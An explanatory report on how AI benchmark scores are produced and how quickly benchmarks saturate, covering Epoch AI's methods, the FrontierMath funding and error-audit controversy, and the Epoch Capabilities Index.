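# How well benchmarks track AI capabilities, and how fast they saturate

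## How benchmark scores are produced and how quickly benchmarks saturate

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. The tasks may be exam questions, mathematics problems or bugs to fix in real software, and the score is usually the percentage of tasks a model gets right. Companies quote these scores when they release a model, and policymakers and investors use them to judge how fast AI is advancing. Most of the interest is in frontier models, whose general performance is at or near the best available when they are released.

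Epoch AI is a research organisation that runs benchmarks, collects results from elsewhere and studies what the scores mean. It publishes the scores on a free website, the Benchmarking Hub. According to Epoch AI, philanthropic grants and donations fund most of its benchmarking, though dedicated grants and commissions have supported some projects. A score depends on much besides the model, so anyone using one from the hub needs to know how it was produced. They also need to know whether the benchmark can still distinguish between the best models, because many benchmarks quickly lose that ability.

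### From a question to a published score

GPQA Diamond is a convenient benchmark to follow because its format is simple. It consists of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from a company that tests models, these are the questions from the larger GPQA set on which experts agreed most often and non-experts had the most trouble.

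Epoch produces a score by sending the chat version of a model each question with an instruction to reason step by step. It adds no other background instructions and leaves the temperature, which controls how random the replies are, at the default. A program searches each reply for a line of the form "Answer: C" and compares the letter with the key. Epoch repeats the test 16 times for most models and reports the mean with a standard error, which estimates how much the mean varies by chance.

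Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four widely used testing packages, which word the prompt differently and set default temperatures anywhere from 0 to 1. These differences seem to matter little for current models on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss averaged between 74% and 80% across different prompts and temperatures, and chance could explain that spread because the benchmark has only 198 questions. The grading rule can also affect scores. Yi-34B-Chat, an older model, averaged 15%, below the 25% expected from random guessing, because a reply in the wrong format scores zero.

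A scaffold (or harness) is the set of prompts, tools, token budget and code around a model during a test. It matters far more when the model has to act than when it only has to answer questions. On SWE-bench Verified, where models must fix real software problems, changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%. Evaluators have to choose between using the same plain scaffold for every model, which makes the comparison fair, and using a polished commercial product, which comes closer to showing the most a model can do.

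Scores also depend on how evaluators connect to the model. They mostly do so over the internet, often through third-party hosts, and Epoch AI found hosts that refused requests, cut replies short or allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-percentage-point difference in scores on one customer-service benchmark between its own interface and the industry's standard one. Hosts also did noticeably worse with a newly released model than with established ones, which matters because new models are the ones people most want scores for.

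The last step is publishing the logs. Inspect, an open-source testing library from the UK government, records the prompt, reply and mark for every question. Epoch puts these records online for most of its own runs, behind a CAPTCHA that is meant to prevent contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Two benchmarks are exceptions. Epoch has not published the logs for MATH Level 5, a set of hard school competition problems, because of copyright discussions, and outsiders can see only the ten public questions for FrontierMath, Epoch's own mathematics benchmark.

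### Who ran the test

Epoch AI's own runs are the easiest to check, but they use only one setup. If that setup works poorly for a model, the score understates what the model can do, and logging the runs doesn't correct for contamination. For other benchmarks, the hub copies results from outside leaderboards, often because the tests would cost too much to run in-house. Epoch AI relies on the creators of these benchmarks to verify the results, and knows less about how they ran the tests.

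Scores that developers report for their own models draw the most suspicion. In one well-known case, Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch measured 55%, plus or minus 3 points. Epoch attributed the gap to differences in test settings but could not tell which settings were responsible, because evaluators often do not publish them.

That gap looks unusual. Epoch AI later compared its own GPQA Diamond scores with the published ones for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. None of the differences was statistically significant. For GPT-5, for instance, OpenAI reported 85.7% and Epoch measured 84.5%. Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch's, but the average excess was only about 0.7 points. The comparison is weak, though, because with standard errors of 2 to 3 points, it would have missed a 4-point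 exaggeration for most of these models. It also covers only one benchmark, which anyone can rerun cheaply. And it can't detect selective reporting, in which developers publish accurate scores but leave out the unflattering ones. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* identifies selective reporting as a risk of relying on developers' reports, and offsets it with in-house runs and independent leaderboards, which report results whatever they turn out to be.

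Epoch AI (2024) launched its benchmarking hub in November 2024 with two benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, arguing that the field relied too heavily on laboratories' claims about their own models. *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (Epoch AI, 2025) describes a February 2025 overhaul that added question-by-question logs and shared code, and made it possible to post many results on the day of a model's release. The hub later added more mathematics benchmarks, software engineering benchmarks and outside leaderboards. An Epoch AI analysis with data up to late September 2025 used 1,123 results from the hub, covering 147 models and 39 benchmarks.

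In autumn 2026, Epoch launched Benchmark Reviews, an "AI benchmark auditing initiative" (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each review places a benchmark in one of three classes: verified, flawed, or not enough information.

### Saturation, stagnation and the real ceiling

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) explains that as models improve, the easy questions are the first that every serious contender gets right, and they then add nothing to a comparison. The ranking therefore depends on fewer and fewer questions.

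Stagnation resembles saturation on a leaderboard because the best models score alike, but their scores are well below the ceiling. In mid-2024, Epoch's results on a set of mock problems for the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, were 6% for GPT-4o, 7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These scores were too close to rank the models, even though nearly all of the test remained unsolved. In December 2024, OpenAI's newly released o1, which works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers, scored 73%. A stagnant benchmark can become informative again in this way because it still has room for higher scores, which a saturated benchmark lacks.

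Even a perfect model would rarely score 100%, because benchmarks contain mistakes. Liang Yue and Eric A. Vance ran 12 models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, and found that the answer key was wrong for 63 of 69 disputed questions, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). A model that answered all 5,406 questions correctly would therefore score at most 98.8%. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) reports that serious flaws may affect 5% of the thousands of benchmarks a Stanford team examined.

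GPQA Diamond has the same problem on a larger scale. Epoch estimates that about 8% of its questions, or about 16 of 198, may be invalid, according to LabIndex, a website that collects facts about benchmarks. A model that answered every valid question correctly and matched the answer key on none of the invalid ones would score about 92%. But the top score on Vals AI's list is 95.45%, or nine questions missed. Either the estimate is too high, or the best models match the key on several invalid questions, by luck or because they have seen the key. In both cases, a lead of one or two points at scores this high is weak evidence that one model knows more science than another.

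### How long benchmarks last

Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks usually saturate in one to three years. On its podcast, host Anson Ho gave a shorter estimate of months for most benchmarks and a year or two for the really good ones. Neither estimate is based on a systematic study of how long benchmarks last, and the two may cover different sets of benchmarks, since those forgotten within months are easily left out of a count.

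GPQA was durable by that standard. It was built at the end of 2023, before models like o1 existed, and experts in each field tested questions from the other fields. In Vals AI's results, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 50%, o1 scored 73%, GPT-5 reached 86% in August 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro reached 92% that November. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, dates saturation to the winter of 2025, two years after the benchmark appeared. Expert validators had averaged 81.3% on the Diamond questions, so the test continued to separate models for months after the best of them had passed the experts.

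Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) called GPQA "clearly saturated", and Vals AI has stopped running it on new models. In Vals AI's final table, fifteen models score between 92.7% and 95.5%. Claude Fable 5.1 ties with Gemini 3.6 Flash, which has less than a sixth of its price per token, and no later release has beaten the first-place model, a preview version from February.

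### The study of 60 benchmarks

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough attempt to measure saturation in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 technical documents from major developers and kept the text-only, well-documented ones that had usable leaderboard data and appeared in at least five reports. They then added others to fill gaps, bringing the total to 60, and 23 researchers recorded the properties of each.

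Their index uses the scores of the top five models. Let s₁ be the best score and s₅ the fifth best, both as fractions. The calculation first estimates how large a gap chance alone could produce:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n_eff]

Here n_eff is the "effective" number of questions, which by default is the square root of the actual number, so that test size does not dominate the result. R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE is the actual gap divided by this standard error, and the index is S = exp(−R²). S equals 1 when the five scores are identical and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the standard error. Akhtar and colleagues count a benchmark as highly saturated when S is at least 0.7 and very highly saturated when it is at least 0.9.

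By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, 14 of them very highly. The paper then examined which benchmark properties were associated with saturation.

| Property | Groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Under 24 months; over 60 months | 42.9% and 54.5% saturated; trend not statistically significant |
| Access to test data | 56 public; 4 private | No meaningful difference |
| Language | 44 English-only; 16 multilingual | English-only saturated more often, but were older (48.9 months against 32.9 on average) |
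| Answer format | 28 closed, such as multiple choice; 31 open | No meaningful difference |
| Questions built from templates | 14 with; 46 without | No significant difference (p = 0.10) |
| Documented quality problems | 40 with; 20 without | More saturation with problems, but these were older too (51.5 months against 30.9) |
| Citations, allowing for age | All | Weak, non-significant link (correlation 0.22, p = 0.12) |

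The paper emphasizes benchmark age most, but its figures hardly support that emphasis. The mean index rises only from 0.51 in the youngest group to 0.60 in the oldest. It is more striking that over 40% of the youngest group had saturated within two years of release, which fits Epoch's estimate of benchmark lifetimes fairly well.

Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of comparable age, and a few, including ARC-AGI's abstract puzzles, had stayed unsaturated for a long time. However, the crowdsourced benchmarks are older overall, and the researchers acknowledge that age may explain part of the difference. GPQA's two years are consistent with their finding, though this is only one case.

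The result on private test sets has drawn attention because it contradicts common advice, but it is the study's weakest result. The first version of the paper, from February 2026, counted 8 private benchmarks. The August version counts 4, with the same conclusion and otherwise the same headline figures. If privacy made no difference, a random draw of four benchmarks from these 60 would still contain no saturated ones about 6% of the time. So even if none of the four private benchmarks had been saturated, a simple count would not have met the usual 5% threshold for significance. The study did not find a protective effect, but its sample is too small to rule one out. The main purpose of hiding questions is to stop models from memorising them, and a model that improves without memorising will saturate a hidden test as well.

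The index also has a problem, because the same scores can get very different saturation ratings depending on n_eff, the effective number of questions. Suppose the best model on a 198-question benchmark scores 94% and the fifth best scores 91%. The default n_eff is about 14, which gives an R of 0.30 and an S of 0.91, or "very high" saturation. Counting all 198 questions gives an R of 1.14 and an S of about 0.28, or "low" saturation. For the actual top five models in Vals AI's GPQA Diamond results, which score from 95.45% down to 93.94%, the same change lowers S from 0.97 to 0.64, or from "very high" to "moderate".

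The ordinary 95% test doesn't separate the invented models under either version, so it really is hard to rank them with this benchmark. But the default requires a very large gap between models. Under it, the fifth model would have to fall to about 66% before the test could distinguish it from a leader at 94%. With the full count, a fall to 88% would be enough. The figure of 29 out of 60 therefore depends a good deal on the choice of exponent.

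A second problem is that S measures only how close the top models' scores are to one another. The definition of saturation in Akhtar and colleagues' paper also requires the best score to be near the ceiling, but they use the best observed score as their estimate of the ceiling, so every benchmark meets this condition. Lowering the invented scores to 44% and 41% raises S to 0.97, even though more than half of the test is unsolved. Such a benchmark has stagnated rather than saturated, though Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that the two are hard to tell apart in practice. The 29 are best read as benchmarks whose top five models have similar scores, for whatever reason.

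Their finding that larger test sets saturate less needs similar care. It is partly circular as evidence about what causes saturation, because the number of questions is part of the index's formula. Quadrupling a test's length, with exactly the same scores, would lower its index from 0.7 to 0.49. The practical advice to use larger tests still holds, since more questions do give finer resolution.

### Whether benchmarks are doomed

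If good benchmarks last two years and each new one costs more, building them may no longer be worth the effort. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) says that the image-recognition tests MNIST and ImageNet drove progress for years, but that the cycle now takes months. It describes a benchmark on which the top model starts at 80% as already obsolete, and recommends a starting score between 0.1% and 10%. Ofir Press, who created SWE-bench, would go further and write questions so hard that models three times better than today's would still score zero.

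A drawback of Press's advice is that a benchmark on which every model scores zero distinguishes between models no better than one on which every model scores 100%. Its makers can only hope that it will become informative later. They may also misjudge what is hard for models. Tom Adamczewski, a senior research engineer at Epoch, designed MirrorCode as a very difficult test in which a model must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Models could do many of the early tasks before he had released it. In one task they completed, the original program was about 16,000 lines long. Adamczewski guesses that an unaided engineer would need several weeks to do the same task, though he calls this estimate extremely speculative.

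Burnham thinks the pessimists have concluded too much from such episodes. "A saturated benchmark is not a problem," he said on Epoch AI's podcast, even if it is saturated on the day of its release, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a definite fact about what models can do. This seems right but incomplete. A score of 95% shows that models can answer questions like these, provided the questions are sound and the models had not seen them. It does not show which of two models is better, which is the pessimists' complaint. How much such a score reveals about useful work is a separate question. For comparisons over longer periods, Epoch uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

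Adamczewski suspects that the benefits of benchmarks may rise along with their costs. Harder tasks are more expensive to write and check, but knowing what AI can do matters more as it becomes more powerful. If every other benchmark were saturated, he argues, the one team with a working test would have something of enormous value. His argument also depends on those who benefit being willing to pay, and Epoch gives its results away.

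Time is a harder constraint. Ho objected that a benchmark that takes six months to build may be obsolete by the time it is released. Burnham would release a small batch of hard questions first and drop the project if models solved them. Adamczewski expects AI to speed up benchmark building too, and guesses that it already doubles his own pace. AI helps less with Epoch's collection of unsolved mathematics problems, because the slow part is thinking of suitable problems and Burnham does not find models very good at that.

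Moritz Hardt, who wrote a recent book on benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Epoch's May 2026 newsletter suggests a fix. Older benchmarks used text-only tasks that were easy to grade and that an expert could finish within hours and do better than any model. The newsletter argues that designers can again build benchmarks that leave models room to improve by dropping any one of these requirements, though this takes more time and money. To go beyond text, for example, Epoch's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models at which step of the manual each part was first used. The best models scored about 40%. By October, Stewart reported that models had become much better at a related task, spotting mistakes in furniture assembly.

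## FrontierMath, its funding by OpenAI and its errors

Epoch AI built FrontierMath because models had nearly saturated older mathematics tests. By late 2024, the best models scored above 90% on GSM8K and MATH, two popular sets of school-level problems. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) presented several hundred new problems from more than 60 mathematicians, and none of the six models tested solved more than 2% of them. Within two years, models had saturated the hardest part of the benchmark. During that time, it emerged that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and could see most of the answers, and later that about two in five of the problems contained errors.

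### How FrontierMath works

Contributors had to write unpublished problems, so that no model could have been trained on them. A program also had to be able to check the answers, which are usually very large whole numbers or exact algebraic expressions. Besiroglu and colleagues wanted guesses to have less than a 1% chance of being correct, and reviewers looked for ways to get the answer without doing the real mathematics.

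In one of the public sample problems, the solver must find a polynomial p of degree 19 for which the curve p(x) = p(y), over the complex numbers, splits into at least three pieces that are not all straight lines. The simplest candidate, x¹⁹, fails because it gives only straight lines. A few further conditions on the coefficients leave only one polynomial, and the solver submits its value at 19, a 25-digit number. The hard part is knowing which polynomials give such a curve, since a computer does the remaining arithmetic instantly. But the grading program checks only the final number, so a model that guesses the right polynomial gets the same credit as one that can prove no other works.

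Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1–3 as running from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student. These tiers originally held 300 problems. In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, with 50 research-level problems. Most came from professors and postdoctoral researchers, who each spent weeks on a small piece of research and condensed the result into one question, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Twelve problems are public, and Epoch calculates its scores from the rest.

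According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the model being tested can write and run Python code, with 30 seconds for each run, and submits its answer as a short Python function. It has a limit of one million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. After using 660,000 tokens, it must answer in its next message. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing.

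### What OpenAI paid for and who knew

Epoch announced FrontierMath on 8 November 2024 without naming a sponsor. On 20 December OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model, and said it had scored just over 25% on the benchmark. Epoch then acknowledged OpenAI's support in its paper, but did not say that OpenAI owned the problems and could see the solutions. In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained on LessWrong, an online forum, that the contributing mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Fortune (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised and said the contract with OpenAI had prevented earlier disclosure.

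Within days, Epoch AI published the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It has access to all the problem statements and solutions, except the solutions to a holdout set of 50 problems. Epoch may test any company's models and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. OpenAI also agreed not to train its models on the material. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that this agreement was only verbal.

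The holdout set did not exist when OpenAI announced o3's score. According to a summary by bruce, an Effective Altruism Forum user, Besiroglu's first reply on LessWrong gave the impression that it did, and Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, corrected this. Glazer believed OpenAI's figure but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it tested o3 on problems whose solutions OpenAI had never seen.

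Besiroglu's account of the contract also seems to conflict with Epoch AI's later statement. Epoch AI said it had needed permission to name OpenAI in public, had requested it before the November launch and had received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. But the agreement had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. The two accounts are compatible if the contract restricted disclosure only of OpenAI's identity and its access to the data. Even so, the contract cannot explain why many contributors were told nothing. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), the director, Jaime Sevilla, admitted that Epoch had told only the contributors who asked.

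Epoch acknowledged that its disclosure to both the mathematicians and the public was inadequate. Sevilla added that OpenAI's position as the only AI company with access had "diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models". He promised that Epoch would keep ownership of its future benchmarks and give AI companies equal access. These statements do not establish whether access could have raised OpenAI's scores, or whether it did.

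### Whether access raised OpenAI's scores

Access to the problems could help a company even if it kept its promise not to train on them. Developers make many choices while building a model, and they can use a large set of hard problems with reliable answers to see which choices work. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, a LessWrong post, raises the possibility that OpenAI had used the problems to validate a process reward model, which grades each step of another model's reasoning. The advantage is limited because OpenAI could have commissioned similar problems elsewhere. But its rivals could not tune their models on these particular problems, so access mainly threatened comparisons between companies.

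OpenAI denied any such use. Nat McAleese, a researcher at the company, wrote that OpenAI "did not use FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3". He said that staff had downloaded the problems long after fixing the training data, and had looked at o3's results only after choosing which version to announce. Outsiders cannot check these claims, but the denial is specific and covers tuning as well as training.

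Epoch published its own test of the released o3 on 18 April 2025, and the model scored about 10%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, took this as a reason to scrutinise benchmark claims more closely. However, when OpenAI reported its figure the previous December, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that o3 passed 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that it did far more computation for each problem. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* adds that the version OpenAI tested had more computing behind it than the one on sale, and that OpenAI's December results also included a lower score.

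Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold or more computation, and notes that OpenAI tested on 180 problems and Epoch on a different set of 290. The choice of problems can hardly explain the whole gap. The released o3 solved 10% of Epoch's problems, or 29, and even if all 29 had been among OpenAI's 180, it would have scored only 16% on that set. More computation, a better scaffold and a different version of the model are likelier causes. The gap is poor evidence of cheating, because a model that had learned the answers would also have done well on Epoch's test, since OpenAI could see most of its problems.

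A better check is to compare an OpenAI model's scores on shared and held-out problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* made this comparison for GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* did so for GPT-5.4 Pro in 2026. By then OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, and the statements and solutions for 28 of the 48 problems in Tier 4.

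| Model and problems | Solutions shared with OpenAI | Solutions held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4, solved in either of two runs | 3 of 28 | 5 of 20 |

Neither difference for GPT-5.4 Pro is statistically significant, and on Tier 4 both models did better on the problems OpenAI had not seen. But the comparison has little statistical power. For Tiers 1–3, the 95% confidence interval for the 10-point gap runs from about 5 points in favour of the held-out problems to about 25 points in favour of the shared ones. OpenAI also has the statements of the held-out problems in those tiers, so it could in principle have worked out the answers. The Tier 4 holdout is stricter because OpenAI has neither the problem statements nor the answers, but it contains only 20 problems.

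Large-scale memorisation is easier to rule out. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that in 32 runs on Tiers 1–3, GPT-5 solved only 134 of the 290 problems even once. A model that had memorised the 237 shared answers would have been marked correct on many more, including problems whose recorded answers were wrong. By June 2026, Anthropic, which had no access, had overtaken OpenAI on Tier 4. The evidence doesn't rule out a modest benefit from access, especially for o3, but it doesn't show one either.

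### The audit

Besiroglu and colleagues reported at launch that about 1 in 20 problems needed correction, based on second reviews of a random sample. The October 2025 article gave the launch estimate, from memory, as 7% and used 10% as a cautious figure. At that time, Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems.

All these figures were far too low. OpenAI found more errors than expected in its own testing, according to henry, and Epoch then began an audit. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 searched for suspect problems, and mathematicians reviewed each one. On 11 May 2026 Epoch announced that the search had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that it believed most of the flags were valid. OpenAI's access had badly damaged the benchmark's credibility, but it also made OpenAI the only AI company able to compare its models' answers with the key.

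Epoch released version 2 on 12 June 2026. In Tiers 1–3 it had corrected 123 problems and removed 5, and in Tier 4 it had corrected 12 and removed 7. The audit changed or removed 147 of the original 350 problems (42%), leaving 338. Some errors may remain. An AI screen finds a mistake most easily when the models disagree with the answer key, so it is less likely to catch one when the models make the same mistake as the problem's author.

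The errors also distorted estimates of how many problems AI could solve. In October 2025 Epoch pooled all its runs of every model and found that 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%, had been solved at least once. It guessed that the models of the time would not get past 70% even with unlimited attempts. After allowing for errors in 10% of problems, it concluded that about 20% were probably beyond them. But the audit later corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in these tiers, about the same share as had never been solved. It is not known how many of the unsolved problems had errors, and some of the errors may have been harmless. Still, errors in the benchmark probably explained a good part of the apparent limit on AI's mathematical ability.

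The audit could raise GPT-5.4 Pro's Tier 4 score from 38% to as much as 73% with no change in the model. In version 1, it had solved 18 of the 48 private problems. If it had missed all 19 faulty problems and could solve the 12 that Epoch corrected, its score would rise to 30 out of 41. Scores from the two versions therefore can't go on the same trend line. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* compares Fable 5's 88% on the new Tier 4 with a score below 10% for Claude Opus 4.5 in early 2026. The older score appears to come from version 1, and if so, part of the rise comes from the corrections.

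Errors can also change rankings, because a wrong answer key penalises only the models good enough to find the right answer. Epoch fixed two Tier 4 problems in January 2026. One had a faulty grader, and when Epoch regraded the old answers, the only models whose scores rose were five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. The test has 48 problems, so each correction was worth about two percentage points.

### Saturation

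In Epoch's first results on version 2, Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, where GPT-5.5 scored about 75%. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the company's new model scored 98% on Tier 4, rounded from 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 private problems. henry gives 90.2% for Fable 5 and 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so Astra led Fable 5 by three problems.

Astra also solved the one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The problem's author, Jay Pantone of Marquette University, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own. When Tier 4 appeared 14 months earlier, in July 2025, the top score was about 5%, and Epoch wrote that AI might not solve some of its problems for decades.

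### Successors made of unsolved problems

Epoch had already begun to replace FrontierMath with problems that no human has solved. Their answers can't leak because nobody knows them, and a solution would be valuable in itself. Solutions are difficult to mark, however, so mathematicians write a separate checking program, or verifier, for each problem in FrontierMath: Open Problems, which began in January 2026 and had 50 problems by July.

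This works when a solution is hard to find but easy to check. One of the problems was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians had looked for one for decades, but a computer can check a proposed grid in moments. In August 2026 an Anthropic researcher reported a solution by three people and Claude, and Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI.

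Most research mathematics calls for a general proof, so it does not fit this format. A verifier also can't establish that no solution exists, and Epoch estimates that 10–40% of the problems may be unsolvable (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). By mid-September Epoch had removed five problems, three of them because of doubts about what the verifiers could check.

Deciding who deserves credit has also been hard. Epoch first recorded a problem about a symmetry group called M₂₃ as solved by humans, because one of the solvers said it would be practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. In September, Epoch introduced a "human + AI" label for cases in which AI was instrumental but did not work alone. OpenAI is still a customer, and is the only organisation that has bought access to the verifiers, but this time Epoch owns the problems and offers the same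 access to anyone who pays.

FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch launched on 1 September 2026, tests proofs directly. A model must prove or disprove each of 68 conjectures in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Because disproofs count, a false conjecture is still a fair task, unlike an Open Problem with no solution. The conjectures come from the many hundreds of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues these problems, chose the 68 from the 652 then open, looking for those that seemed most interesting and difficult. He had earlier criticised the use of his site as a benchmark, because many of the problems that AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques.

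Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures, or 3%, for $218 and $247. Four other models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets, and its total rose to five at a cost of more than $220,000. Success varied between attempts, and Astra disproved one conjecture in two of four attempts, which cost $405 and $1,384.

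The scores may understate mathematical ability, because a model must find an argument and also translate it into Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem earlier in 2026, the written proof was 18 pages long and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the paper could cite. But the fixed budget and published failures correct a fault that Adamczewski and Bloom point out in the companies' announcements, which report successes without saying how many problems the model attempted.

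The number of unsolved problems is falling quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October 2026, many of them through OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Those solutions may enter the training data of later models. Epoch addresses this by comparing such models only on conjectures that were still open at their training cutoff. That would leave 51 for a model trained on data up to the end of October.

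## How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

Epoch AI introduced the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in October 2025 to compare models that are too far apart in capability for any single benchmark. For example, GPT-4, released in March 2023, would score close to zero on the tests that suit the best models of late 2026, and the tests that suited GPT-4 are now saturated. The ECI estimates one number for each model's general capability from whichever benchmarks it has been tested on.

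*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. Google DeepMind, whose Gemini models appear in the ranking, funded the paper, and two of the five authors work there. Epoch AI says the index is an independent product and that it has full rights to it. The code is public, so anyone who suspects bias can rerun the calculation.

### The formula

Ho and colleagues assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

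score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the score is 50%. The slope, α, sets how fast the score changes as C moves away from D. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions has a low slope, because models of very different ability each get some of them right. The slope is high if the questions are all about equally hard, since a small increase in capability can then take a model from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all.

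The capabilities in this table are estimates from the paper. The two benchmarks are invented, and both have a difficulty of 2.3.

| Model | Capability (C) | Score if α = 4 | Score if α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 6% | 0.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 21% | 4% |
| o1 | 2.28 | 48% | 45% |
| o3 | 2.51 | 70% | 89% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 80% | 97% |

The steeper benchmark separates o1 from o3 twice as widely, but it hardly distinguishes the two oldest models.

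The formula also implies a lifetime for each benchmark. A score of 10% corresponds to α(C − D) = −2.197, and a score of 90% to +2.197. The best models' capability therefore has to rise by 4.39/α to take their score from 10% to 90%, and if capability rises by g units a year,

years from 10% to 90% = 4.39/(α × g)

Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year. At that rate, the invented benchmark with a slope of 4 would last two years, and the one with a slope of 10 about ten months. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks saturate in one to three years, which would correspond to slopes from about 8 down to 2.7. These figures are only illustrations because real scores don't follow the curve exactly and errors in a benchmark can keep scores below 90%.

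The lifetime formula doesn't include difficulty, so harder questions delay when models start to score but don't change how quickly the benchmark saturates after that. Ofir Press's advice to write questions far beyond today's models would therefore delay a benchmark's useful life without extending it. Extending it requires questions that cover a wider range of difficulty.

### Fitting the scale

Ho and colleagues estimated C, D and α, which can't be observed directly, from 1,324 scores covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. These scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Models tested on several benchmarks provide the links needed to compare the rest.

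Suppose model X scores 73% on benchmark P and 27% on benchmark Q, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1. The formula then puts P's difficulty one unit below X's capability and Q's difficulty one unit above it. Model Y was tested only on Q and scored 50%, so its capability equals Q's difficulty, one unit above X's capability. The formula therefore predicts that Y would score 88% on P.

A computer makes all these comparisons at once using least squares. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, and predicts each score. It then adjusts these values until the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores is as small as possible. A small penalty on large values prevents extreme estimates. Without it, the estimated capability of a model that scored 0% on everything would fall without limit, because each decrease would improve the fit.

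The scores alone can't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them while halving the slopes. Someone has to choose a zero and a unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. In the paper, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the published index, Epoch sets the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those models are 0.84 units apart in the paper, so one of its units equals about 24 ECI points.

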